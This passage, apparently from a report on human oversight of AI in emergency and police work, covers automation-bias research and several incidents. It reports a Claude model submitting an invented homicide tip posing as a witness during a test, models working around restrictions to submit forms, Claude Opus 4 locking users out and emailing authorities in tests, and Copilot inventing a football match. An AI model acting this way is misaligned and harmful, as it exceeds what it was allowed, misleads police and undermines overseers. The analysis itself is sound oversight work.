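| Supervision with power to interrupt | A non-emergency call that an AI assistant is handling, a patrol on its way to an address | A message to thousands of phones, which nobody can take back |
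| Review afterwards | Audits of finished calls, plate hits and AI-written reports | Any case where the harm has already happened |

Approval suits actions that are hard to undo. Police usually have days to check a face match before an arrest, and a supervisor can approve a public alert in minutes. Even a dispatcher about to transfer a caller to a nurse line can take ten seconds to ask whether the patient can stand. Approval makes less sense for live translation, because an interpreter who had to approve every sentence could translate the call instead.

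How well a person can supervise depends on how much they have to watch. Suppose a dispatcher supervises 12 calls at once, each lasting three minutes. The dispatcher then has 15 seconds for each call, enough to spot the word "unconscious" in a transcript but not to notice that a caller sounds frightened. A patrol is easier to supervise because the dispatcher can radio new instructions until the officers meet someone.

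Reviewing calls afterwards can reveal repeated errors, such as the software confusing the same two streets, but too late to help the callers affected. Reviewers need to sample calls that the software treated as routine as well as those it flagged. If they check only the flagged calls, they will find false alarms but not the emergencies it missed.

### Five conditions

Oversight can change an outcome only if the person has all of these:

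1. **The underlying evidence.** They can hear the recording, see the photograph or read the original message, along with the software's conclusion.
2. **Knowledge of the tool's errors.** They know roughly how often it is wrong and what its mistakes look like.
3. **Time.** They can finish the check before the action does harm.
4. **Authority to refuse.** Their refusal actually stops the action, and nobody punishes them for a reasonable delay.
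5. **A source that the tool did not supply.** They can compare its output with something that would probably differ if the output were wrong.

Agencies often provide only some of these. Seattle's dispatchers have the authority to refuse a prompt, but they can't learn which kinds of prompt tend to be wrong because nobody tracks callers after a transfer.

People most easily overlook the reviewer's need for another source to check the output against. Without one, a reviewer can judge only whether the output looks reasonable, and wrong outputs often look reasonable.

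### When a second reviewer adds nothing

Suppose a system produces 1,000 wrong leads, and a reviewer who examines the evidence misses 10% of them, letting 100 through. A second reviewer who works independently and also misses 10% lets through 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1% of the wrong leads.

If the second reviewer instead sees only a note that a colleague has confirmed the lead, they have nothing that could reveal the mistake. Nearly all of the 100 wrong leads then get through, and the combined miss rate stays near 10%, although the file shows two approvals in either case.

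Reviewers can also share a blind spot, even when both examine the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 wrong leads are plate-reader hits, and in 80 of them the camera read the plate correctly but the list entry was out of date. The photograph can't show this, so each reviewer misses all 80, plus 20 of the other 920. Each catches almost all of the 20 that the other missed, but together they still miss about 8% of the errors. A third reviewer looking at the same photographs would barely help, but a phone call to the force that made the entry might catch most of the 80.

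Requiring extra approvals also blocks true leads. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of true leads, independently of each other, and both must approve a lead, they will block almost 10% of true leads. In a kidnapping, one of those leads may point to the house where the victim is held. It is therefore safer to have the second reviewer report disagreements to the commander than to give each reviewer a veto.

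### Experiments on people who use automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead someone to act on a wrong alert, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured how often people missed problems this way while monitoring a simulated flight. Participants without an automated aid noticed 97% of the test events, while those with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them.

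Few experiments have used live emergency calls. The Copenhagen trial did, and it found no clear benefit from alerts about cardiac arrest. Most other evidence comes from medicine, the armed forces and online tasks.

In a 2015 study, David White and colleagues tested people on a task similar to a police face search. Participants looked for a target in lists of candidates that face-recognition software had picked from a passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners with long training did better than both groups by 20 percentage points. A police force therefore can't assume that officers will learn to spot false matches just by using the system.

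Experience gave partial protection against wrong advice in a 2023 study of 27 radiologists by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from AI. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Results like these don't apply directly to a control room. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did work that matched their jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Online workers earn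 more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to question the advice. A dispatcher who knows that a patient may die has much more reason to question it, but may also have little time to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared decisions made under time pressure by 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

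The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason.

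That conclusion needs caution. The researchers made each piece of advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and paying attention to the description could not improve anyone's answers. The cadets also had less need of advice, because they were better at recognising the aircraft to begin with. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would produce.

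People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling staff to distrust AI may therefore replace one kind of error with another.

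### An experiment in which advice helped

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a display summarising the patient's information in others, and a display with both a summary and a recommendation in the rest. The researchers wrote the AI's output and made some recommendations wrong.

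Clinicians made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions. But there was no clear difference between the two kinds of support either, so the study doesn't show whether the recommendation caused the improvement.

The timing of the advice may have helped. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view, so they could use it to check their reasoning. Some valued this, while others worried that the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them. A simulation with 35 people can't show how many patients such a system would save, but the participants were specialists doing a version of their own work, so the study is more relevant to dispatchers than most tests on online workers.

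### Tests of remedies

One way to use this effect is to ask for a person's judgement before showing them the software's. Earlier studies reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that this makes people less likely to accept the software's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Users also find such systems less useful. In a call centre, the approach therefore makes most sense where people accept advice too readily, such as when an address looks plausible. It could make matters worse where people already ignore good alerts, as may have happened in Copenhagen.

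Time pressure makes it harder to decide whether to show people the AI's advice first or ask for their own judgement first. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start moved further away from it when they had more time. In another, people gave their own answer first and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In both, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first. A third experiment found that, under time pressure, showing the advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy. None of the three experiments tested experts, but the results suggest that asking for a judgement first takes longer and may lead people in a hurry to stick with their own mistakes.

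Showing people the AI's uncertainty has also had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that displaying the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to rely on it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can use a warning that an address is doubtful only if they have another way to find the right one. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have reduced overreliance in some studies and increased it in others.

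Making corrections easy is a more practical step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If call-takers can accept an address with one click but have to fill in three fields to change it, they will leave some wrong addresses uncorrected just because of the extra effort.

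Better software can also make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Airport baggage screeners face a similar problem because they rarely see a real bomb, so their software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images to test them. A call centre could likewise insert wrong addresses into training calls and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed.

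### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that he put the bag in his pocket and minutes later several police officers pointed guns at him. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

The school uses Omnilert, AI software that searches camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how the district handles the alerts. Trained safety staff review each alert, either validate or cancel it, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and others receive the same alerts, but only for awareness.

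Omnilert sent its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator who worked with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officers arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon."

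Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook a new text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

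The three safety reviewers saw the image, had enough time and reached the right conclusion in about two minutes. But they lacked effective authority to refuse, because their cancellation stopped only the official route to the police. The principal could still start a response by phone.

The principal had the video, but all the information available to the principal came from Omnilert. It is also unclear how much the principal knew about the tool's errors. Investigators heard that principals had received training in person, but found no attendance records to confirm it. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so anyone who knew that figure would have expected this alert to be false too. The cause of the alert is still disputed. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed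 it to the position and movement of Allen's hand.

The officers were in the worst position because the alert reached them as a report of a person with a weapon, and nothing in the official timeline indicates that they knew about the image or the cancellation. A facilitator from their own department had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before they arrived.

The inspector general found that 15 people had received this alert and recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district told administrators to take concerns directly to senior safety staff, and one such conversation would have stopped the response. Showing the cancellation across the video itself would be more reliable, because anyone who watched it would see that reviewers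 had rejected the alert.

### The football match that never happened

West Midlands Police had weeks to check their information in a case that was not an emergency. The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had to decide whether to recommend excluding the Israeli club's fans, and the police were its main source on the risk.

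Officers briefed the group on 7 October, and two days later its chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. A senior officer replied by letter on 10 October with claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the information in the letter came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi's fans should receive no tickets.

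After strong public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider the matter on 24 October. In a longer written report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023. No such match took place, because West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. Any list of the season's results would have shown this.

Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined the report for the Home Secretary. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) records that someone at the force attributed the false match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He identified seven other inaccuracies in the report. For instance, it said fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told his inspectors that a Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal.

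The invented match appeared in a report written for the later meeting, so it can't explain the original decision. The letter of 10 October matters more because it gave the chair claims from an AI search while the group was still deciding. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, although he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind. AI was not responsible for every error. The report put the number of officers who policed the Amsterdam match at 5,000, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption", but Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200.

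Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted their existing beliefs. The claim of a previous match in Britain suited a report about the risk from Maccabi's fans, which may be why nobody checked it.

The advisory group had the time and power to reject the police recommendation, but it lacked the underlying evidence. It saw the force's conclusions without the searches behind them and did not seek another source. The committee criticised it for not doing so, pointing out that the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Adding more members would not have helped if they had all relied on the same police report.

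The force's senior officers could not allow for Copilot's errors because they did not know it had been used. The committee saw evidence that its use was unauthorised and that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not initially know about it. He told the committee in December that the false match came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search, then corrected this in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. The officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents never went through the intelligence unit, so the people best placed to check the claims could not do so.

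The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which investigates serious complaints against the police, wrote to the committee in August about its investigation. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the investigation covers possible gross misconduct by Guildford and three other officers and staff. The force says it has stopped using AI for similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommends strong quality checks on intelligence produced with AI. The inspectorate also wants members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI, and a person to verify the result. That person would need to check a fixture list or the Dutch reports, because asking Copilot again could produce the same mistake.

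### Checks that run while responders travel

All these checks take time, and delay can kill. A person in cardiac arrest may not survive an extra two minutes spent confirming an address, and a kidnapper may move or kill a victim while police wait for a second opinion. If a centre applied every check to every call before sending anyone, the delays would probably do more harm than the checks prevented.

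But sending help and acting at the scene are separate decisions, and many checks can be made between them. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. A call to the district's safety office during that time could have revealed the cancellation. It would not have delayed the officers' departure, and they could have turned back or approached Allen without drawing their guns.

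The check has to finish before officers meet anyone, not just before they force a door. Allen was outdoors, and the danger to him began when officers got out of their cars. If a patrol is only a minute away, the check may not finish in time. The officers then need to know that the lead is unconfirmed, so they can look for a weapon before pointing their own at anyone.

Staff also can't use travel time to check the software's recommendation when it is to send nobody. If a dispatcher transfers a patient to a nurse line, no ambulance is on the way, so every minute of checking delays any ambulance the patient turns out to need. In doubtful cases, it is safer to send an ambulance first and cancel it if the nurse finds that the patient doesn't need it, although this ties up the ambulance in the meantime.

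Some checks have to wait until officers arrive, because they involve seeing the house or speaking to a neighbour. The commander then decides whether to enter at once or check first, based on how quickly the danger is growing.

### A procedure for an address supplied by AI

In this example, the woman at 40 Alder Court reports a break-in, and the software writes her address as 40 Elder Court. A call centre could handle the AI-supplied address as follows.

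1. **Ask first.** The call-taker asks the caller to repeat the address and name a cross-street before looking at the software's version. If the two differ, both stay on the screen. A caller who is hiding and can't speak skips this step.
2. **Send help.** If someone may be in danger, the dispatcher sends the nearest unit at once and tells the officers that the address came from software and is unconfirmed.
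3. **Check another source.** A named colleague listens to the recording and compares the address with something the software did not use. For an address taken from speech, this could be the phone's location. For one taken from a phone's location, it could be what the caller says or a call back to the number. For one taken from a photograph, it could be a booking record.
4. **Report the result.** The dispatcher radios one of three results before the officers arrive: confirmed, contradicted or unchecked. The dispatcher also names the source, and the officers repeat the message back.
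5. **Hold back if in doubt.** If the address is contradicted or unchecked, officers stop out of sight and look for signs of the emergency. They go in without waiting if they see or hear someone in immediate danger.
6. **Withdraw errors everywhere.** When someone rejects the address, the software marks it as rejected on every screen where it appeared. The dispatcher calls any unit that hasn't acknowledged the change.

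The call-taker may mishear the name too, but the phone's location would show that the caller is across town from Elder Court. If that check takes 90 seconds and the drive to Elder Court takes six minutes, the dispatcher can redirect the officers four and a half minutes before they would have reached the wrong address. If the software had the right address, the check does not delay help for the caller.

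"Unchecked" has to be a separate result, because officers who hear nothing may assume that somebody has confirmed the address. It will be common in a small centre with one person on duty at night. That centre could ask a neighbouring one to check the address, or the second officer in the car could check it on the way.

Afterwards, staff should record where the emergency actually was, whether the check found any error and whether the result reached the officers in time. A centre that finds many errors but tells officers too late needs a faster way to pass them on. If officers keep finding errors that the check missed, the centre needs a better source to check against.

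## AI systems and companies that contact the police

When call centre staff doubt an address that their software supplied, they can usually check it with the caller. But some reports now begin with an AI system or the company that runs it, and police may not know whether there is a witness. A chatbot or AI agent can start a police response in three ways, which differ in what a person has vouched for.

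| How it starts | Who vouches for the facts | What police still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent sends a report itself | Nobody, unless a person approved it first | Whether a witness exists and whether anything in the report happened |
| Company staff read a conversation and refer it | The reviewers, but only for what the user wrote | Whether the user meant it, and where the user is |
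| Police obtain the records | The company or the device, but only for what someone typed | Who typed it and whether it was true |

When police obtain records, they usually already have a case. In the search for Mali and Liel Yahalomi, for example, the women's chatbot history was one lead among several. A report from an AI agent or a company may be the first police hear of a case, so they have less to compare it with.

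### The Philadelphia homicide tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The tip appeared to come from a person. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

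In a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, an Anthropic model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a particular street at the time. It also asked police to get in touch, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH). The model had seen nobody, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the page didn't describe a suspect. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Clubic) adds that the model left the name and contact fields blank, so police couldn't have replied.

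The tip named the right street, but the model had taken it from the police's own page, so the match was not an independent check. A detective might still have thought the tip fitted the case. Cybercheck's report on Phillip Mendoza had the same problem, because it placed him at an address that police had supplied.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give personal details or send anything that could do damage, but had not ruled out submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions leaves out any that its author didn't think of, and a model may not follow the list anyway. Anthropic's account of the incident, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several other cases, including one in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Testing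 software that blocks every submission to a real site until a person approves it would have prevented both this incident and the government website case, regardless of the instructions.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. They met on 8 October, and Anthropic published its account on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, but the nine days it then took to tell the police would also have mattered if a detective had been working on the tip.

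The company stopped the test and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checks how reliably its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour. It is changing its training too, because it attributes most of the cases it found to "persistence", its term for a model working around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Training can teach this by mistakenly rewarding a workaround. That explanation fits the Philadelphia case less well than the others, because no restriction blocked the model there. It had an open form and an instruction to find something to do on the page.

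### Why the spam filter is weak protection

Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never gone to the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that vets tips, and officials did not explain why it was marked as spam. According to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, the department also requires a person to review every tip to stop automated submissions from getting through. The incident is poor evidence that this review works, because the tip never reached the people who would have investigated it. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a few vague sentences came from an AI model or a nervous witness.

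Spam filters typically check features such as wording, links and repeated messages, which can't establish whether anyone was on a street on the night of a murder. If a filter flagged this tip because its contact fields were blank, the same rule could discard a tip from a real witness who was afraid to leave a name.

Suppose a filter stops 95% of invented tips and 5% of real ones. In a month with 200 real tips and one invented one, it will probably stop the invented tip, but it will also discard 10 real ones. If agents send 2,000 invented tips the next month, 100 will reach detectives alongside 190 real ones, so about a third of the tips detectives read will be false. A more capable model might also write a more specific tip, perhaps naming somebody. Ringing every tipster back would drive away witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Whoever runs the agent is much better placed to stop the report,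 because they can see that a machine is about to send it.

### Agents that try to report wrongdoing

The Philadelphia model was filling in a form as an exercise, but an agent might also contact the police to report its own user for a suspected crime. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had done this in tests. Testers gave the model control of a computer, a scenario involving serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "take initiative". The model sometimes locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to the media and law enforcement, according to BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025). Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said this wasn't possible in normal use. Anthropic warned that a model given incomplete or misleading information could make such reports in error.

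Ordinary users now have agents that can send emails and fill in forms, so the technical barrier to an AI system contacting the police is lower than it was in 2025. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that once people know an AI system can inform the police, legislators and law enforcement will insist that it should. So far, the companies have let their staff, not the AI system, decide whether to contact the police.

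### How OpenAI reported Darren Zhou

In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began talking to ChatGPT about a recent break-up. Court records quoted in International Business Times UK's *If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can* include the message "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month." He described waiting for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. He also wrote about kidnapping and sexually assaulting her.

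ChatGPT itself contacted nobody, although the headline of that article credits it with flagging the threat to the FBI, and the web title of a Polish report on the case also says the AI alerted the authorities. The Polish report, Super Express' *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI*, draws on The Palm Beach Post and explains in its text that an automated system flagged the conversations and OpenAI passed them to the authorities. Under the company's rules, a small team of employees can read conversations that suggest a user plans to hurt someone, and the company can refer serious cases to the authorities.

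The FBI contacted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office six days before the arrest, according to La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida que usó ChatGPT*. Deputies received about two months of Zhou's messages, without the chatbot's replies. One deputy wrote that the messages showed "rehearsal and planning" and were not just emotional outbursts. The missing replies could have changed how deputies read the messages, for example by showing that the chatbot was helping Zhou write a thriller.

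Deputies then visited the woman. She had been afraid of how Zhou would react to the break-up and had not reported him, but she had kept screenshots of messages he sent from app-generated numbers after she blocked him. Detectives compared the screenshots with the chats, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. The comparison helped detectives check whether the chats were only fantasy, because it showed that Zhou was threatening an actual person. It could not confirm that he had guns, because both sets of messages came from him. He told ChatGPT that he had guns and sent the woman pictures of guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

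Deputies arrested Zhou on 29 May. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning he accepted the plea and sentenced Zhou without entering a felony conviction. Zhou received eight years of probation, including two years of electronic monitoring, and may not contact the woman.

The referral brought police to someone in danger who had not called them, but it may have come too late to stop the attack Zhou described. If he wrote in March that he would kill her by the end of the month, his deadline had passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office heard from the FBI. The published accounts don't give the date of OpenAI's report, so it's unclear whether most of the delay occurred at the company or at the FBI.

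### Referrals of Claude conversations

Anthropic also refers conversations to the police. In September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. Software flagged the conversation and the company's reviewers reported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. She faces a felony charge, and a court has yet to decide whether she is guilty. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she told investigators she used Claude as a kind of diary and denied intending an attack.

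In August, the FBI alerted police in San Antonio to questions in an Anthropic chat about a shooting at a nearby primary school, and police arrested a 22-year-old man. In San Francisco that month, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest the user.

In these cases, a reviewer can judge how specific a threat is but can't visit the user or ask a neighbour about them. A company that refers a conversation to the police should therefore mark which claims nobody has checked. It should also send the surrounding messages along with the most alarming ones, because officers who read only "new gun" may arrive expecting to be shot at.

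### Tumbler Ridge and the cost of silence

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, at a home and the local secondary school. OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier because of conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company banned the account and that staff debated whether to tell the police. They decided not to, and the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for referral, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*.

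British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company could have prevented the shooting. The allegation is hard to prove. Canadian police said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to the owner. A referral from OpenAI would have reached a force that already had reasons to worry, and the combined information might have prompted another visit. But what police already knew had not enabled them to prevent the attack, and nobody can say what they would have done with a report about an account that OpenAI had closed.

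Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging the threshold fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and how many of their users went on to hurt anyone. If only one in several thousand did, a lower threshold would have sent police to thousands of people who had no intention of hurting anyone. Most of them would suffer little harm from a conversation at the door, but some would face armed officers or a criminal charge.

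In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in California. According to TechCrunch, she alleges that OpenAI's software flagged her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, but that an employee restored it the next day. She also alleges that the man used ChatGPT while stalking and harassing her, and that OpenAI failed to act on her warnings about him.

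If she is right, human review made things worse by reversing a correct flag. Her warnings would also have given OpenAI evidence from outside the conversation, which it normally lacks. Florida detectives could take Zhou's threats more seriously once they had his former girlfriend's screenshots. Similarly, a company that receives a complaint from a possible victim could compare it with any flags on the user's account before deciding whether to refer the user to the police, but only if the people who handle complaints can see those flags.

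### When the companies say they will call

OpenAI says on its website that trained reviewers may refer a case to law enforcement if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to the South Korean news article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). After Tumbler Ridge, the company told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and no longer required users to state a target, a method and a time for reviewers to find a risk imminent. OpenAI said it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account under the new criteria.

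Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, is broader. The company may disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". When the police request data in an emergency, the test is narrower and requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic counted no such requests in the second half of 2025, but that count excludes referrals the company makes on its own initiative, so outsiders can't use it to work out how often Anthropic contacts the police or how often those referrals are mistaken.

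Both companies say only that they may refer a case, so a user can't predict whether they will. OpenAI's rule, as reported, concerns threats to other people. That fits a user like Zhou, but it doesn't clearly cover a victim who types that a man has locked them in a basement. Anthropic's rule does cover that victim, because its wording is "any person."

### Whether an assistant should call for a captive user

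Phone assistants such as Siri can already call the emergency services when a user tells them to. A harder case is an assistant that would decide to call because of what a user has written. The best argument for allowing this is that a captive may have no other way to get help. Advice to call 911 would not help her if she had a laptop but no phone, or if her kidnapper was within earshot and checked her call log but ignored a chatbot window.

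There are probably few such people, since someone who can reach a chatbot can often also email a friend. But the assistant answers immediately, even if the friend is asleep.

Fiction is the most obvious difficulty, because a character in a story can use the same words as a real captive. People write thrillers and play games with chatbots, and some will type "I've been kidnapped" to see what happens. O'Reilly's article raises the question of how an AI system, or a person, is supposed to tell planning a murder from writing a murder mystery.

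Suppose that in one week 1,000 users write that someone is holding them captive, and 20 of them really are captives. The assistant calls the police for 18 of those 20, and mistakenly for 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 27% of its 67 calls are about real captives. The extra work would be trivial for American call centres, which by NENA's estimate take about 240 million calls a year. The danger is in how police might respond to each call. In the earlier example of a possible kidnap house, forced entry was better than doing nothing only when the chance that the victim was there exceeded 37.5%. A 27% chance is below that threshold, but it easily justifies a text message from a call-taker or a visit from an officer.

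Deliberate abuse would be harder to contain than honest mistakes. Swatters currently have to deceive a call-taker themselves. If an assistant made calls, they could deceive the assistant instead, and the report would carry a well-known company's name. One person could do this from hundreds of accounts. Even without malice, automatic calls can overwhelm a small emergency call centre. In the winter of 2022–23, The New York Times reported that centres near American ski resorts were receiving dozens of calls a week from iPhones and Apple Watches that had mistaken skiers' falls for car crashes.

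Location is the other serious problem. A chatbot in a web browser may have only an internet address, which indicates a city at best. American 911 calls are routed to a local centre based on the caller's location, so a call from a company's server could reach the wrong one. A phone that calls for help after detecting a crash reports its own position and gives its owner a countdown in which to cancel. A loud countdown would help a skier stop a false alarm, but in a kidnapping the captor could hear it and kill the captive.

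These objections are strongest against an assistant that calls without anyone's approval. They are much weaker when the user approves the message, or when a trained person at the company reads the conversation first and contacts the right centre.

### What an assistant can do short of calling

The assistant should first ask a question the user can answer in one word, such as whether they can safely send a text. It doesn't need to decide whether the story is true, because advice on getting help does almost no harm if the user is writing a novel. In many parts of the United States, people can text 911. In Britain, someone who rings 999 from a mobile and can't speak can press 55 when prompted to let the operator know the call is genuine.

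An assistant running on a phone can draft the text and leave the user to send it with one tap. The message might read, "I am being held and can't speak. Ground floor, blue door, trains close by." Where texting is available, sending the message from the user's own phone directs it to the local centre and gives the call-taker a number to reply to. The user also vouches for the facts, so the message is an ordinary emergency report that software helped write.

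A user who doesn't know where they are can still describe what they see and hear. The assistant can ask about signs, the view from a window or how long the journey took, and pass on the user's own words. It should not infer a street address from "trains close by". It should also avoid spoken replies and notifications, and tell the user how to hide the conversation quickly.

If a user can communicate only through the chat, the assistant can ask permission to alert the company's reviewers. A reviewer could then ring the call centre for the most likely area and explain that the report comes from an unverified conversation, when the last message was sent and how the company estimated the location. If the user stops replying, the reviewer has to decide what to do without them. Silence may mean that the kidnapper has returned, or that the report was a prank and the user has left. The company would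 need reviewers on duty at all hours and a direct number for each call centre, because a referral that takes days or goes to the wrong city would not help a kidnapping victim.

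## Legal duties, testing and accountability

Most call centres and police forces that check an AI system's output do so under their own policies, which they can change. Some of these checks are becoming legal duties. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, though its rules apply in stages. The main ones for emergency and police systems don't apply until December 2027.

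### Emergency calls under the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which it lists by purpose. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry on emergencies, point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III. That entry covers AI "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", AI that dispatches responders or decides who gets them first, and AI that sorts emergency patients.

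The supplier of a high-risk system must test its accuracy, document its limits, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must appoint competent people to oversee it. If that organisation is a public body, it must also assess how the system could affect people's rights before first using it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give examples of what each entry covers. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

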